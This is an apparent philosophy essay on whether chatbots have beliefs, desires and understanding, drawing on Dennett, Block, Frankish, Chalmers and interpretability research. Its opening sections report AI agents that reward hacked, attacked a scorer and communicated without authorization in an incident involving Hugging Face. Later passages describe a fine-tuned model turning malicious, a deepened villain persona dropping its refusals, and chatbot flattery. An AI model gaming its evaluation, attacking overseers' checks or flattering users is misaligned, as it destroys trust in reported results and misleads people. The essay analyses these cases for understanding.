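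Researchers at Anthropic use the same standard on a smaller scale. They say a good explanation of a model's behavior should help people predict what the model will do when its input changes. In one of their examples, a model called Gemma makes a coding error, supposedly because some parameter names mislead it. If so, renaming the parameters should remove the error. Their system, CHIVE, automatically generates such pairs of explanations and altered inputs.

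OpenAI's own account of the attack sounds closer to the design stance than to an account of beliefs, since it describes tendencies that training can produce. Olson (2026) reports in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that the company pointed to extreme persistence on difficult tasks, unauthorized communication, and "reward hacking", which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. These tendencies explain why the agents cheated and didn't give up, but on their own they do not explain why the agents turned their attention to the scorer when they already had a way to cheat. The two accounts also lead to different predictions for the rerun. Agents that are merely persistent might keep attacking no matter what they were told about the scorer, while agents that were worried about it should stop.

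Olson mainly objects to a different reading, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He wrote about the agents as a civilization, with frustration, conspiracy and members who sacrificed themselves, and compared one agent to Alexander the Great. She replies that there is no evidence that the agent he quotes felt emotion or grasped mortality. Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* likewise says that the agents were pursuing the goal they had been given, not acting out of ambition or loyalty. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, warns policymakers against this whole way of interpreting models.

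The objection about emotion is a fair criticism of Patel, but Mint and Social Europe still use the intentional stance, in a more modest form. Mint mentions a goal and what the agents did to reach it. Social Europe denies that the agents had goals of their own, but says what they assumed and didn't know. The stance justifies only the attributions that improve predictions. Saying "they thought the scorer would check their methods" lets us predict what the agents would do under other conditions, but it isn't clear what anyone could predict from the comparison with Alexander.

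Even the modest version leaves out why some agents on the message board joined the attack and others did not, since a belief about the scorer that they all shared cannot explain the difference. Roughly 500 of the agents did not join, and Social Europe reports that a minority refused, calling the attack unethical and outside the scope of their task. Smolin and Wilder's experiment with separate lines of reasoning suggests looking at what each agent had written before it decided, since copies of one model can start from the same prompt and reach different conclusions.

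## How much should be attributed to a chatbot, and to what exactly?

Even if the agents that attacked Hugging Face believed that the scorer would check their methods, it is still unclear what other mental states to attribute to them, and whether the belief belonged to the model or to each running copy of it. Both questions also arise for an ordinary chatbot. Dennett's rule was to attribute no more than prediction requires, which is why he denied that his thermostat had beliefs about heat. For a chatbot, this means starting with a description that attributes no mental states and adding to it only when the addition predicts something new.

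### A library that writes new sentences

A photocopier knows nothing about Shakespeare, but a biography of him that it copies is still about him. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that language models are a cultural technology of this sort, like a library or a printing press. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop the idea in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* and call it "bibliotechnism".

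According to bibliotechnism, a language model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, and its words have only derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word has basic meaning because a person with beliefs and intentions wrote it. Each printed copy inherits that meaning through a chain of causes leading back to the author. Nobody has to supervise the copying, so if a loose page blew into a faulty photocopier, the accidental copies would still refer to Shakespeare.

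The difficulty is that language models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald approach this problem through two simpler programs. One picks single words at random from human texts and prints them in a row. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to Shakespeare, but if it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the row as a whole means nothing, like sand that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence. The other program replaces any name in a human sentence with a different one. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false and possibly new, but meaningful. This program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence, so the result inherits more than the meanings of separate words.

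Language models do not edit one sentence at a time, so they must preserve a more general property of their training text. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that this property is intelligibility. A model trained on intelligible text almost always writes intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish. Preserving grammar alone would not be enough, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new sentences can inherit their meaning from the people who wrote the training text.

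*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* attributes even less to chatbots, arguing that their outputs have no literal meaning because models cannot plausibly have the intentions that literal meaning requires. A photocopier has no intentions either, but the page it copies is still meaningful because the biographer who wrote it had the necessary intentions. The two views differ over whether a model's new sentences are enough like copies for the same reasoning to apply.

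Bibliotechnism explains a lot while attributing very little to the chatbot. If a chatbot writes that Balzac married in Berdychiv, the sentence can be about Balzac, and a reader can learn something from it, even if the chatbot believes nothing. But the view predicts little more than that the next reply will make sense. It gives no reason to expect the chatbot to name Berdychiv again when the question changes.

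### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald then present a problem for the view they have defended. They asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for the person, and give true facts so the user could guess who it was. ChatGPT described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, grew increasingly paranoid, served on the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction.

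The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody in the training text had ever used it for him, so the model cannot have inherited the reference from that text as a photocopy does from its original. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. In a harder version, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. Nobody can have referred to those parts before, because they did not exist.

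A bibliotechnist could attribute the missing intention to a person instead of the model. One candidate is the developers. A thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, and the reading still refers to that temperature because the makers intended the thermometer's readings to do so. But two teams could build the same model, one for use as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if the invented names meant something only when the first team's copy produced them. Another candidate is the user, but a random text generator could produce the same prompt by accident, and the reply would seem no less meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald think the bibliotechnist's best hope is the reader's interpretation, but readers can also find meaning in marks left by the wind.

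Interpretationism solves the problem more simply. On a standard theory, a person introduces a name by intending it to refer to someone. Interpretationism holds that a system has an intention whenever attributing it explains the system's behavior well enough. So if the best explanation of the reply is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, then it does intend this, and the name refers in the ordinary way. The attribution also leads to new predictions, such as that the chatbot will say Marion Starlight came from Arras, trained as a lawyer and died in 1794.

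Lederman and Mahowald conclude that novel reference is evidence of beliefs, desires and intentions for anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true. It will not persuade someone who is sure that interpretationism is false, and a determined bibliotechnist can still deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone.

### Balzac's wedding

In *What are large language models doing?* (2024), the philosopher Keith Frankish also begins with the theory of belief most favorable to the models. He distinguishes "deep" theories, which treat beliefs as internal states that cause behavior, from "shallow" ones such as Dennett's, which treat having a belief as being disposed to respond appropriately in a wide range of situations. He chooses a shallow theory because it sets no conditions on what is inside the system, and then asks how many mental states the models have even by this lenient standard.

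Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 a series of questions about Balzac's wedding. It answered that Balzac married Ewelina Hańska in Berdychiv, Ukraine, that he was not in Rome that day, and that the bride was in Berdychiv too. Frankish then supposed that Sally wanted to visit the town where her favourite author, Balzac, married, and ChatGPT answered that she should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks that someone could have predicted these answers only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married there. By the same reasoning, it has millions of other beliefs. In one of his other trials, however, it gave Paris as the location.

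Explaining an action requires desires as well as beliefs. A person who tells Sally about Berdychiv usually wants to help her. Frankish sees no reason to attribute this desire to a chatbot. On Dennett's method, we attribute to a thing the desires it ought to have given its needs, and a chatbot has no needs that helping Sally would satisfy.

He compares a chatbot to a chess computer. The simplest motive that explains the computer's moves is a desire to play chess, and it doesn't play for fun or to pass the time. He argues that a chatbot likewise wants only to play what he calls the chat game. In this one-player game, text arrives from an unknown source, and the player has to reply as a cooperative speaker would, with something informative, truthful, relevant and clear. The source can change the rules, for example by asking for a reply in verse.

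Frankish holds that chatbots perform only one type of intentional action, making a move in the chat game. On his view they do not inform, advise, warn or apologize, although people may learn something or feel reassured from reading the replies. He describes chatbots as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but only one goal.

Frankish stops there because he thinks further desires would add no predictive power. He also rejects a leaner interpretation, in which the chatbot only wants to predict the next word. To predict its answers about Balzac that way, we would need to attribute very detailed beliefs about sequences of words to it, which would be no easier than taking the design stance. He admits that if we could observe only what people say, we might have to interpret them as playing the chat game too. But people also act, and their words fit their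 actions in ways that only a richer set of desires explains.

That comparison with people is the best part of his argument, and it limits his conclusion to systems that only exchange text. The Hugging Face agents spent days running programs and breaking into computers. We could have predicted very little of this from a desire to give cooperative replies, so Frankish's own reasoning supports giving such agents more goals. Shanahan makes a similar point about belief in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), where he says that we need less caution about the word as developers add vision and then a robot body or an avatar. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also find action the harder question. They argue that models have robust internal representations, but they leave open whether models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

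The chat game account may attribute too little even to ordinary chatbots. If someone asks for help forging a prescription, a purely cooperative partner would help, but most chatbots refuse. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) attribute to chatbots the desires to be helpful, honest and harmless, along with any goals that the prompt supplies. The desire to be harmless predicts the refusal. Frankish could add a rule against harmful moves to the chat game, but the rules would then include what Goldstein and Lederman treat as a desire.

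### Playing a part

Suppose a chatbot plays the murderer in a detective story and says that it hates the victim. The hatred is useful for predicting the murderer's next lines, but it would be a mistake to count it among the chatbot's own desires. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, recommend applying folk psychology to the character and describing the model as playing the part. They say the same about the helpful assistant, the part that post-training teaches the model to play by default.

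One of their examples is a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has to think of an object. A person would choose an object and stick to it, but the chatbot may only keep its answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object each time. The description "it is playing someone who is thinking of an object" would predict this behavior well, unlike "it is thinking of a teapot." The same doubt applies to Marion Starlight, since GPT-4 may not have settled on Robespierre before it wrote the first few facts. Newer models that write out hidden reasoning can record their choice before they start, in which case it is more accurate to say that they have an object in mind.

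Congdon objects that a single prompt can turn the assistant into a villain and reverse its apparent beliefs. He takes this to show that those beliefs are predictions about what would fit the context. Attributing the beliefs to the character partly answers him, since saying different things as Iago and as Othello doesn't show that an actor has no beliefs. But an actor also has beliefs of his own, which would make him leave the stage if the theatre caught fire. It isn't obvious that a model has similar beliefs of its own.

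Some evidence suggests that characters differ in depth. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, distinguish superficial roles from personas, which are stable sets of dispositions that recur and affect behavior on many subjects. They describe a model trained to answer a coding question with a command that deletes every file in a folder. It then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and named Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner. Attributing an "evil" persona to the model lets us predict the dinner answer from the coding answer, which attributing separate beliefs about files and guests would not.

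In work on Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, a helpful assistant that is merely playing him still refuses harmful requests, but a model that researchers have pushed more deeply into the character does not. The assistant persona is therefore usually like an actor playing a role, and treating it that way helps to predict when the performance will stop. But the assistant is itself a character produced by training, and the deeper version of Voldemort shows that another character can replace it.

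### Flattery and invented books

Some chatbot habits are hard to predict from any single stance. For example, chatbots often flatter users by agreeing with whatever they say. The intentional stance explains this as the chatbot recognizing the user's opinion and wanting to please. The design-stance explanation is that people tend to rate answers they agree with more highly, and training on those ratings makes agreement more likely.

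Each explanation predicts something the other doesn't. If the chatbot wants to please, a user who praises a poem and one who criticizes it should get opposite verdicts. The design explanation predicts which models will flatter most, and that changing how people rate answers should reduce the flattery. Parsimony is also a reason to be careful with the word "flatter", since a flatterer says things he doesn't believe. To justify the word, someone should first ask the chatbot for a verdict without revealing an opinion. If it has no steady view of the poem, it is only agreeing with the user.

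Chatbots also invent references, such as a book that doesn't exist but has a plausible title and a real publisher. The design stance best predicts when this will happen. Real references follow a strict format, so a model that has learned the format can fill it with likely names, especially on an obscure subject where it has seen few real books. It would be misleading to say that the chatbot wants to deceive anyone, because that would predict that it chooses carefully when to lie.

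The intentional stance becomes useful again once the chatbot has made a mistake. Lederman and Mahowald imagine that a chatbot, with no evidence, says that a professor named Lu teaches at Harvard. Attributing this false belief to the chatbot helps predict that it will go on to say that Lu's office is in Cambridge. Someone who dealt with invented references every day would therefore need the design stance to guess which claims to check and the intentional stance to guess what else the chatbot will say if it has made one up.

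We also combine the two stances with people, explaining slips of the tongue by how speech works and the rest of the conversation by what the speaker thinks. The combination is legitimate, but it weakens the argument from usefulness, because beliefs and desires explain less of the behavior each time we switch to the design stance. With a chatbot, we have to switch in the middle of simple factual answers, where we seldom would with a person.

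### Which thing has the beliefs?

So far "the chatbot" has been the subject of every attribution, but it could refer to several things. Frankish raises the problem in a footnote, where he assumes that the agent is a copy of the model running on a server but allows that the agent might exist only for the length of a chat.

One candidate is the model, meaning its design and weights. Chalmers rejects it because the model is an abstract object that stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. A particular machine is not much better, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and each machine handles many conversations at once. In his abstract for the Simons Foundation, Chalmers says we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains the idea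 with Amazon's shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world but is still a real cart that keeps its contents.

Two kinds of virtual entity are possible. A virtual instance is one model running in one conversation, whichever machines it runs on. A thread, which Chalmers prefers, is a series of instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. The two differ when a company switches models in the middle of a conversation, which starts a new virtual instance but continues the same thread.

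Beckmann and Butlin argue that switching a conversation to a new model creates a new mind. As a model writes, it stores the results of its earlier calculations and uses them to choose each new token. When researchers gave Claude a line that ended in "grab it" and asked for a rhyme, an internal representation of "rabbit" was active before it began to write, and it produced "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have received the words but not the stored results, so it would have had to process the conversation from the beginning and might have aimed for "habit" instead. If the same model moves to another machine, it recreates almost exactly the same stored results, so Beckmann and Butlin think it can count as one continuing instance.

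Two other proposed candidates are based on personas. The believer might be the part of a virtual instance during which one persona is active, or whatever inside the model produces that persona in every conversation where it appears.

To see how much the candidates differ, suppose Ann receives four replies. Model A writes the first as a helpful assistant on a machine in New York, and the second in the same persona on a machine in Texas. It writes the third, still in Texas, as "Aura", Chalmers's name for the conscious beings that many people tell him they have discovered in their chatbots. Model B writes the fourth in California as a helpful assistant. Meanwhile, model A is chatting to Ben as a helpful assistant on the New York machine.

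| What the believer is | How many believers answered Ann? | Did one of them also answer Ben? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 2 | Yes |
| A model on a particular machine | 3 | Yes |
| A virtual instance | 2 | No |
| A thread | 1 | No |
| A persona within one instance | 3 | No |
| A persona across all of a model's conversations | 3 | Yes |

Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance view and the two persona views are the strongest candidates, and do not choose between them. Personas have more coherent sets of values than virtual instances do. But they also consider Phineas Gage, the railroad worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain. Most people think he remained the same person, partly because he kept his memories. Aura can similarly access everything the assistant said and did earlier in the conversation, which makes it awkward to call Aura a new mind.

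In a small experiment, researchers took a conversation in which a model had adopted a persona called Aura and altered only the stored results from the model's own earlier replies, pushing them towards the assistant persona. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the original model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the altered one called itself a "language model" every time. The persona therefore seems to depend partly on a record that belongs to one conversation. This gives some support to the view that whatever holds the beliefs does not extend beyond the conversation, but the researchers tested only one model and describe the results as preliminary.

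The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates because he thinks the steps of a conversation are too weakly connected psychologically for anything to persist through them. On his view, the character people seem to be talking to is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026) defend the characters against this charge in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. The title recalls the film *Cast Away*, in which a stranded man named Chuck befriends a volleyball he calls Wilson. Unlike a chatbot, the volleyball gives no answers that people could try to predict.

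### Why it matters for understanding

An interpretationist can say that the believer is whichever of these things the intentional stance predicts best. Goldstein and Lederman take this approach, looking for entities whose behavior follows from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. They conclude that the believers are instances. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attributing beliefs to personas would also predict Aura's behavior.

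Whether it is best to attribute a mental state to the model, the conversation or the persona depends on what someone wants to predict. To predict whether a chatbot will explain "alibi" correctly to its next user, it is best to consider the model, since the ability comes from training and appears in nearly every conversation. Whether it will leave almonds out of a recipe depends on the conversation, in which the user may have mentioned an allergy. Whether it will help with a forgery depends mostly on its persona. Among humans, the same person knows the word, remembers the allergy and refuses to commit the crime. According to the argument from usefulness, a system has whatever mental states the best predictions attribute to it. If those predictions divide the states among a model, a conversation and a persona, it is unclear which system has them all.

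To say that a chatbot understands a concept is to predict that one subject will have several abilities together, such as defining the concept and applying it. Researchers often test a definition in one conversation and an application in another, then report both results under the model's name. If each conversation has its own believer, this is like testing one twin on definitions and the other on examples, then crediting both with the combined result. That is reasonable if the twins are nearly identical, but copies of a model can reach different conclusions about the same case.

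An instrumentalist can accept this, because a useful fiction may have a different subject for each purpose. A realist about understanding has to say more, and could read "the model understands alibis" like "Labradors swim well", which is a generalization about individual dogs. The sentence would then mean that nearly every instance of the model, at least in its assistant persona, understands alibis. Researchers can test this claim, but it is narrower than what most people mean when they say that a chatbot understands.

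Whether a chatbot is one believer across all its conversations or a different one in each also affects what counts as a disagreement. Suppose Ann says the chatbot understood a clause in her contract, and Ben says it completely misunderstood the same clause in his. If they were talking to the same believer, at least one of them has probably misjudged it, but if each conversation had its own, they could both be right.

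## Does it matter what goes on inside the system?

Two systems that do exactly the same things are a harder test for the argument from usefulness than Ann and Ben's chatbots, which had done different things. Anyone who takes the intentional stance will attribute the same beliefs, desires and understanding to both systems, because those attributions predict the behavior of both equally well. Realists about mental content object that only one of the systems may understand what it says, depending on how each produces its words.

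### The machine that looks up its replies

The standard example is Blockhead, an imaginary machine that looks up each reply in a list of all possible conversations. Block used it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue against the idea that behaving intelligently is all there is to being intelligent.

Block first made that idea as strong as he could. The Turing test relies on human judges, who may reject an intelligent machine because it sounds like a machine, or accept a stupid one. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. Block therefore removed the judge from his improved definition, which says that a system has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks nobody happens to make.

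This definition avoids an objection that refutes similar accounts of pain. A good enough actor can behave exactly as if he were in pain when he isn't, so there must be more to pain than pain behavior. But it is hard to see how an unintelligent system could pretend perfectly to be intelligent, since keeping up the pretence would seem to take intelligence.

Block imagined a machine that could pass a conversation test without being intelligent. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit in a test of fixed length, such as an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints a fourth from one of them. It would pass any test of that length on whether it understood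 the word "alibi", but Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster.

In *Sense and Content* (1983), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke applied the same idea to an imaginary body that looks human but has no brain. Its sense organs send radio signals to a computer on Mars, which stores a table listing a movement for every possible history of stimulation and sends back the right one. Unlike Dennett's puppets, the body has no operators. People who met it would predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, as they do with other people.

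Block's Blockhead argument allows that something could think without working the way people do. He also imagines that we meet Martians, contribute to their journals and enjoy their films, and that psychologists then discover that Martian minds process information quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent after all. He claims only that some ways of producing the right words, such as looking them up, do not involve intelligence. So on his view, a language model's differences from a brain are not evidence that it lacks intelligence.

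### Why nobody could build the table

An obvious reply is that no such table could exist. If a conversation is 1,000 words long and the vocabulary contains 50,000 words, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations, or roughly 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. A very large language model has about 10¹² parameters, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Most of those word sequences are gibberish, and Blockhead needs to store only the sensible ones, but this helps much less than one might expect. The table below shows what happens if only ten words, or only two, could sensibly come next at each point. The last column is based on the generous assumption that a model could store one whole conversation in each of its trillion parameters.

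| Possible next words | Conversations of 1,000 words | Longest conversations a trillion entries could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ | 2 words |
| 10 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 12 words |
| 2 | 10³⁰¹ | 39 words |

A language model that can hold a sensible 1,000-word conversation on any subject must therefore work out its replies from something vastly smaller than a list of them. It has to use regularities in the language and perhaps in the things people talk about. This is a strong reason to think that fluent chatbots are not Blockheads, but it doesn't show which regularities they use, since thousands of shallow rules of thumb would also take up far less space than the table.

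The reply also does not answer the main objection, which is about what is possible. Interpretationists say that being a believer *consists* in being predictable from the intentional stance. Suppose someone claimed that a genuine banknote is one that nobody can tell from a genuine banknote. Pointing out that no forger is that good would not defend this claim, because a perfect forgery would still be a forgery.

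An interpretationist could accept that Blockhead understands. Dennett's account of real patterns seems to require this, since "it believes that its client is innocent" would be as good a short description of Blockhead's replies as of a lawyer's. In defence of this answer, we can fairly doubt our intuitions about a table with 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ entries, because we probably picture something more like a filing cabinet, which could not hold a conversation.

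Another answer is to credit the understanding to the people who wrote the table, just as we would credit a friend with the poetry he composes and whispers to a man who recites it to woo someone. But the same table could in principle come about by a very unlikely accident, and then there would be no author to credit.

The interpretationist could instead limit the claim to systems that could actually exist. This is the most sensible answer, but it makes successful prediction only evidence that a system works in one of the right ways, which is how Cappelen and Dever treat it. How the system works is then a further fact beyond the success of the predictions, which contradicts the third step of the argument from usefulness.

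### What researchers find inside

Since a real model cannot be a lookup table, researchers have tried to find out what it does instead. Goldstein and Levinstein collect the conditions that philosophers have proposed for an internal state to represent the world, and check language models against them. The state should carry information about the world and affect what the system does. It should take part in something like ordinary reasoning, and its relations to other states should mirror the relations among the things they represent. It should also result from some process of selection, which they think training provides.

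Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained probes, which are small separate programs whose only input is the network's internal activity, to predict whether each square held a black piece, a white piece or nothing. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

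The probe's high accuracy alone does not show that the model uses this information, because the probe might have computed the board from traces of the past moves. The researchers therefore changed the activity that seemed to represent a piece's colour, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. They also tested the model on new games. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves, and a model trained only on games that began with three of them did equally well on games that began with the fourth, none of which would appear in a table of the training games.

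Another small network learned addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. At first it worked much like a lookup table, giving the right answer to every sum in its training data but doing badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data it did well on new sums too, because it had learned a general method that amounts to adding positions on a circle. It then lost the parts that had stored memorized answers.

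Each of these networks does only one thing, but there is some similar evidence for larger models. Researchers who probed Llama-2, which Meta trained on text alone, found that its internal activity for place names was arranged much like the places on a real map.

Goldstein and Levinstein also report less favorable results. Some researchers think that Othello-GPT chooses its moves by thousands of one-off rules instead of a few principles. Models that learned "A is B" have sometimes failed to answer correctly when asked about B. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations exist but are extremely complicated and sensitive to context. They conclude that there is quite strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they allow that a Roomba may also meet some of the conditions for doing so to some degree.

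They are much less sure that models have dispositions to act, which they think belief and desire require. They don't think being limited to text rules these out, since a person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs and desires. Models also show signs of strategy. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. After playing the proposer, GPT-4 asked for a smaller share when it became the responder. Coding agents are better evidence, because they break a job into parts, run tests and try again when a plan fails.

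An agent's goals come from the user's instructions, and Goldstein and Levinstein worry that its apparent desires may be a mix of tendencies from different stages of training. They consider instability the most serious threat, because a small change in a prompt can produce very different behavior. One possible answer is that each conversation contains a different agent. Another is that the model has a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to achieve it. In that case, the contradictions would be evidence that the model lies, not that it has no beliefs.

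The difference between the answers isn't enough to decide between these explanations. Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will become easier for representationalists, who hold that a belief is an internal state with a certain content and a certain role in producing behavior. Researchers can inspect everything inside a model, which they can't do with a person.

### Looking for beliefs in the network

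Chalmers wants researchers to use this access to find out what a system believes and wants. He traces the project to a disagreement in the 1970s. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from behavior alone. David Lewis allowed the interpreter to know every physical fact about the person, including what happened in the person's brain. For an AI system, Chalmers replaces the physical facts with computational ones, which include the system's weights, internal activity, history, inputs and outputs.

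His goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and similar states. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, 80% confidence that moving the queen to a particular square will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. Dennett's chess player had to guess most of these entries.

Current methods fall well short. In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers found the part of a language model that seemed most important to its saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and altered it so that the model put the tower in Rome. The model then responded as if it had a new belief, advising people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when the researchers prompted it with "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower, as a person who thought the tower had moved could easily have done.

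The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* summarizes Chalmers's view of two other methods. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate features, found more than 34 million features in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Many correspond to recognizable concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but few correspond to a whole belief. Some models also write out their reasoning, but this often misdescribes how they reached the answer. Chalmers expects thought logging to take decades.

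In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that researchers can find beliefs this way without first studying behavior more carefully. They distinguish believing something from accepting it. A defence lawyer may accept her client's innocence for the purposes of a trial, and argue from it, without believing it. Both states guide what she says, and both have to fit with the rest of her case. We can tell them apart by changing the situation, for example by asking whether she would let him look after her children. A belief should respond to new evidence but stay the same when only the stakes change, whereas she may drop an acceptance as soon as she leaves court.

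A probe that finds a "true" signal for "the client is innocent" could be detecting either state, or it might not be detecting truth at all. Researchers usually train such probes on sentences they have labelled true or false, and a probe could do well on these by detecting whether most experts would agree with a sentence. One early probe of this kind failed on sentences containing "not".

Friedman and Duede support their argument with an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish produce electric fields that help them locate things in the dark. Researchers first studied the fish's nervous systems by applying electrical signals to the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they learned that prey produce much more local signals. Testing with local signals then led them to discover a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

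The fish are a good example of why behavior should come first, but the discovery was about what happens inside them. Friedman and Duede agree that internal methods may produce important results, and deny only that these are most of what there is to learn. They propose varying a model's instructions, tools and conversation length, and observing what it does. In an experiment they recommend as an example to follow, researchers asked chatbots whether to ban single-use plastics and then had them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the chatbots had debated the subject or read about it, both their opinions and choices often changed.

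Friedman and Duede point out that this result is useful whether or not the chatbots have beliefs. They are right, since anyone deciding where to use a chatbot would want to know it. But the experiment cannot show whether the chatbots changed their minds or only accepted a new premise for the rest of the conversation. Friedman and Duede criticized probes for missing this same distinction.

The two kinds of evidence work better together. Suppose a law firm tells a chatbot to assume that a client is innocent. Researchers could first check a probe for truth on many unrelated subjects, including sentences with "not", then vary the stakes and watch both the probe and the replies. If the chatbot kept arguing for the client's innocence while the probe kept indicating that the chatbot represented him as guilty, that would suggest it had accepted the assumption without believing it. If the probe's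 readings followed the instructions as closely as the replies did, the chatbot might have no steadier opinion behind its replies. The probe's readings would mean little without the earlier tests.

### Explaining the mind away

Sceptics often argue that once we know more about a model, we no longer need to attribute a mind to it. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues examine two such arguments in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), one based on models' fragile behavior and the other on how models come to produce their answers.

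In the argument from fragile behavior, sceptics take a model's failure on a slightly altered puzzle as evidence that it memorized the original rather than understood it. A tutor would probably reason the same way about a pupil who did well on her arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests.

Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a single failure rarely settles this, because something else may have interfered. Language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", but a model may receive that word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. People fail in predictable ways too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say "two" without noticing that it was Noah.

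Models made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of his injured son, "That boy is my son!" The traditional solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash. They seem to have recognized the riddle too quickly, as people do with Moses and the Ark.

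This defence works well for isolated failures but less well for a regular pattern of them. If a model often defines concepts correctly and then misuses them, a defender needs a believable reason why the ability so often fails to show. Researchers might find one inside the model. For example, the model might represent which words rhyme, but another process might override this when the model writes a poem. If researchers found no such representation, the tutor's suspicion would be much more plausible.

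The argument from training takes two forms. The first is that mental states are unnecessary for explaining what models do. For example, a model trained on human writing will report feelings whether or not it has any. Grzankowski and colleagues find this plausible for consciousness, but they do not think it works for reasoning. A model may have to reason to predict the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", so explaining its output as word prediction need not rule out explaining it as reasoning. Similarly, an explanation of what someone's neurons did does not usually rule out an explanation of what she was thinking.

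They also point out that "it only predicts the next word" fits any output a model could produce, so we can't use it to predict which problems the model will get right. If we instead say that the model can work out what other people believe, we can predict that it should also succeed with new stories about people with false beliefs.

The other form of the argument is that models have the wrong history to understand anything. Emily Bender and colleagues claimed in 2021 that text from a language model has no communicative intent behind it, because the model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that models may have learned to represent what people think and want, particularly when developers trained them on human preferences. They add that nobody has established that understanding requires a particular history.

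General facts about training and arithmetic do not rule out a mind, but a specific discovery about how a system produces its words might count against one. Every language model multiplies matrices, and knowing this leaves open whether the model reasons. Learning that a system looks up each reply in a table is more informative, and most people who learn this about Blockhead stop thinking that it understands. A sceptic who could show that a chatbot's answers about contracts came from stored passages, with no representation of who owes what to whom, would have a much better argument than one who only mentioned next-word prediction.

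Grzankowski and colleagues defend "modest inflationism". They treat people's widespread habit of attributing mental states to chatbots as evidence that chatbots have them, though this evidence can mislead. They think it can justify attributing states that a plausible theory defines in undemanding terms, such as belief, desire and knowledge, but they advise more caution about consciousness. The Eliza effect makes the habit weak evidence on its own. The position is more convincing when it relies on tests of whether a model meets the conditions of such a theory, including tests of its internal workings.

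### When internal evidence would change the answer

Suppose a chatbot answers fifty questions about alibis well, and we conclude that it understands the concept. Researchers then find that all its answers depend on features for common phrases in crime fiction, and that nothing inside it tracks where the suspect was at the time of the crime. We should now expect it to fail when a suspect's whereabouts matter but the wording is unfamiliar. If it does fail, we were wrong to say that it understood alibis. An interpretationist can accept all of this, because the internal evidence led to a better prediction and a more accurate attribution.

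The same is true of the choice between lying and having no settled view, or between believing and accepting. In each case, we can use internal evidence to choose a description, then check that description against what the system does next. This makes the intentional stance more precise without threatening it. A defender should welcome such evidence, since the stance is only as good as the beliefs and desires people attribute to the system.

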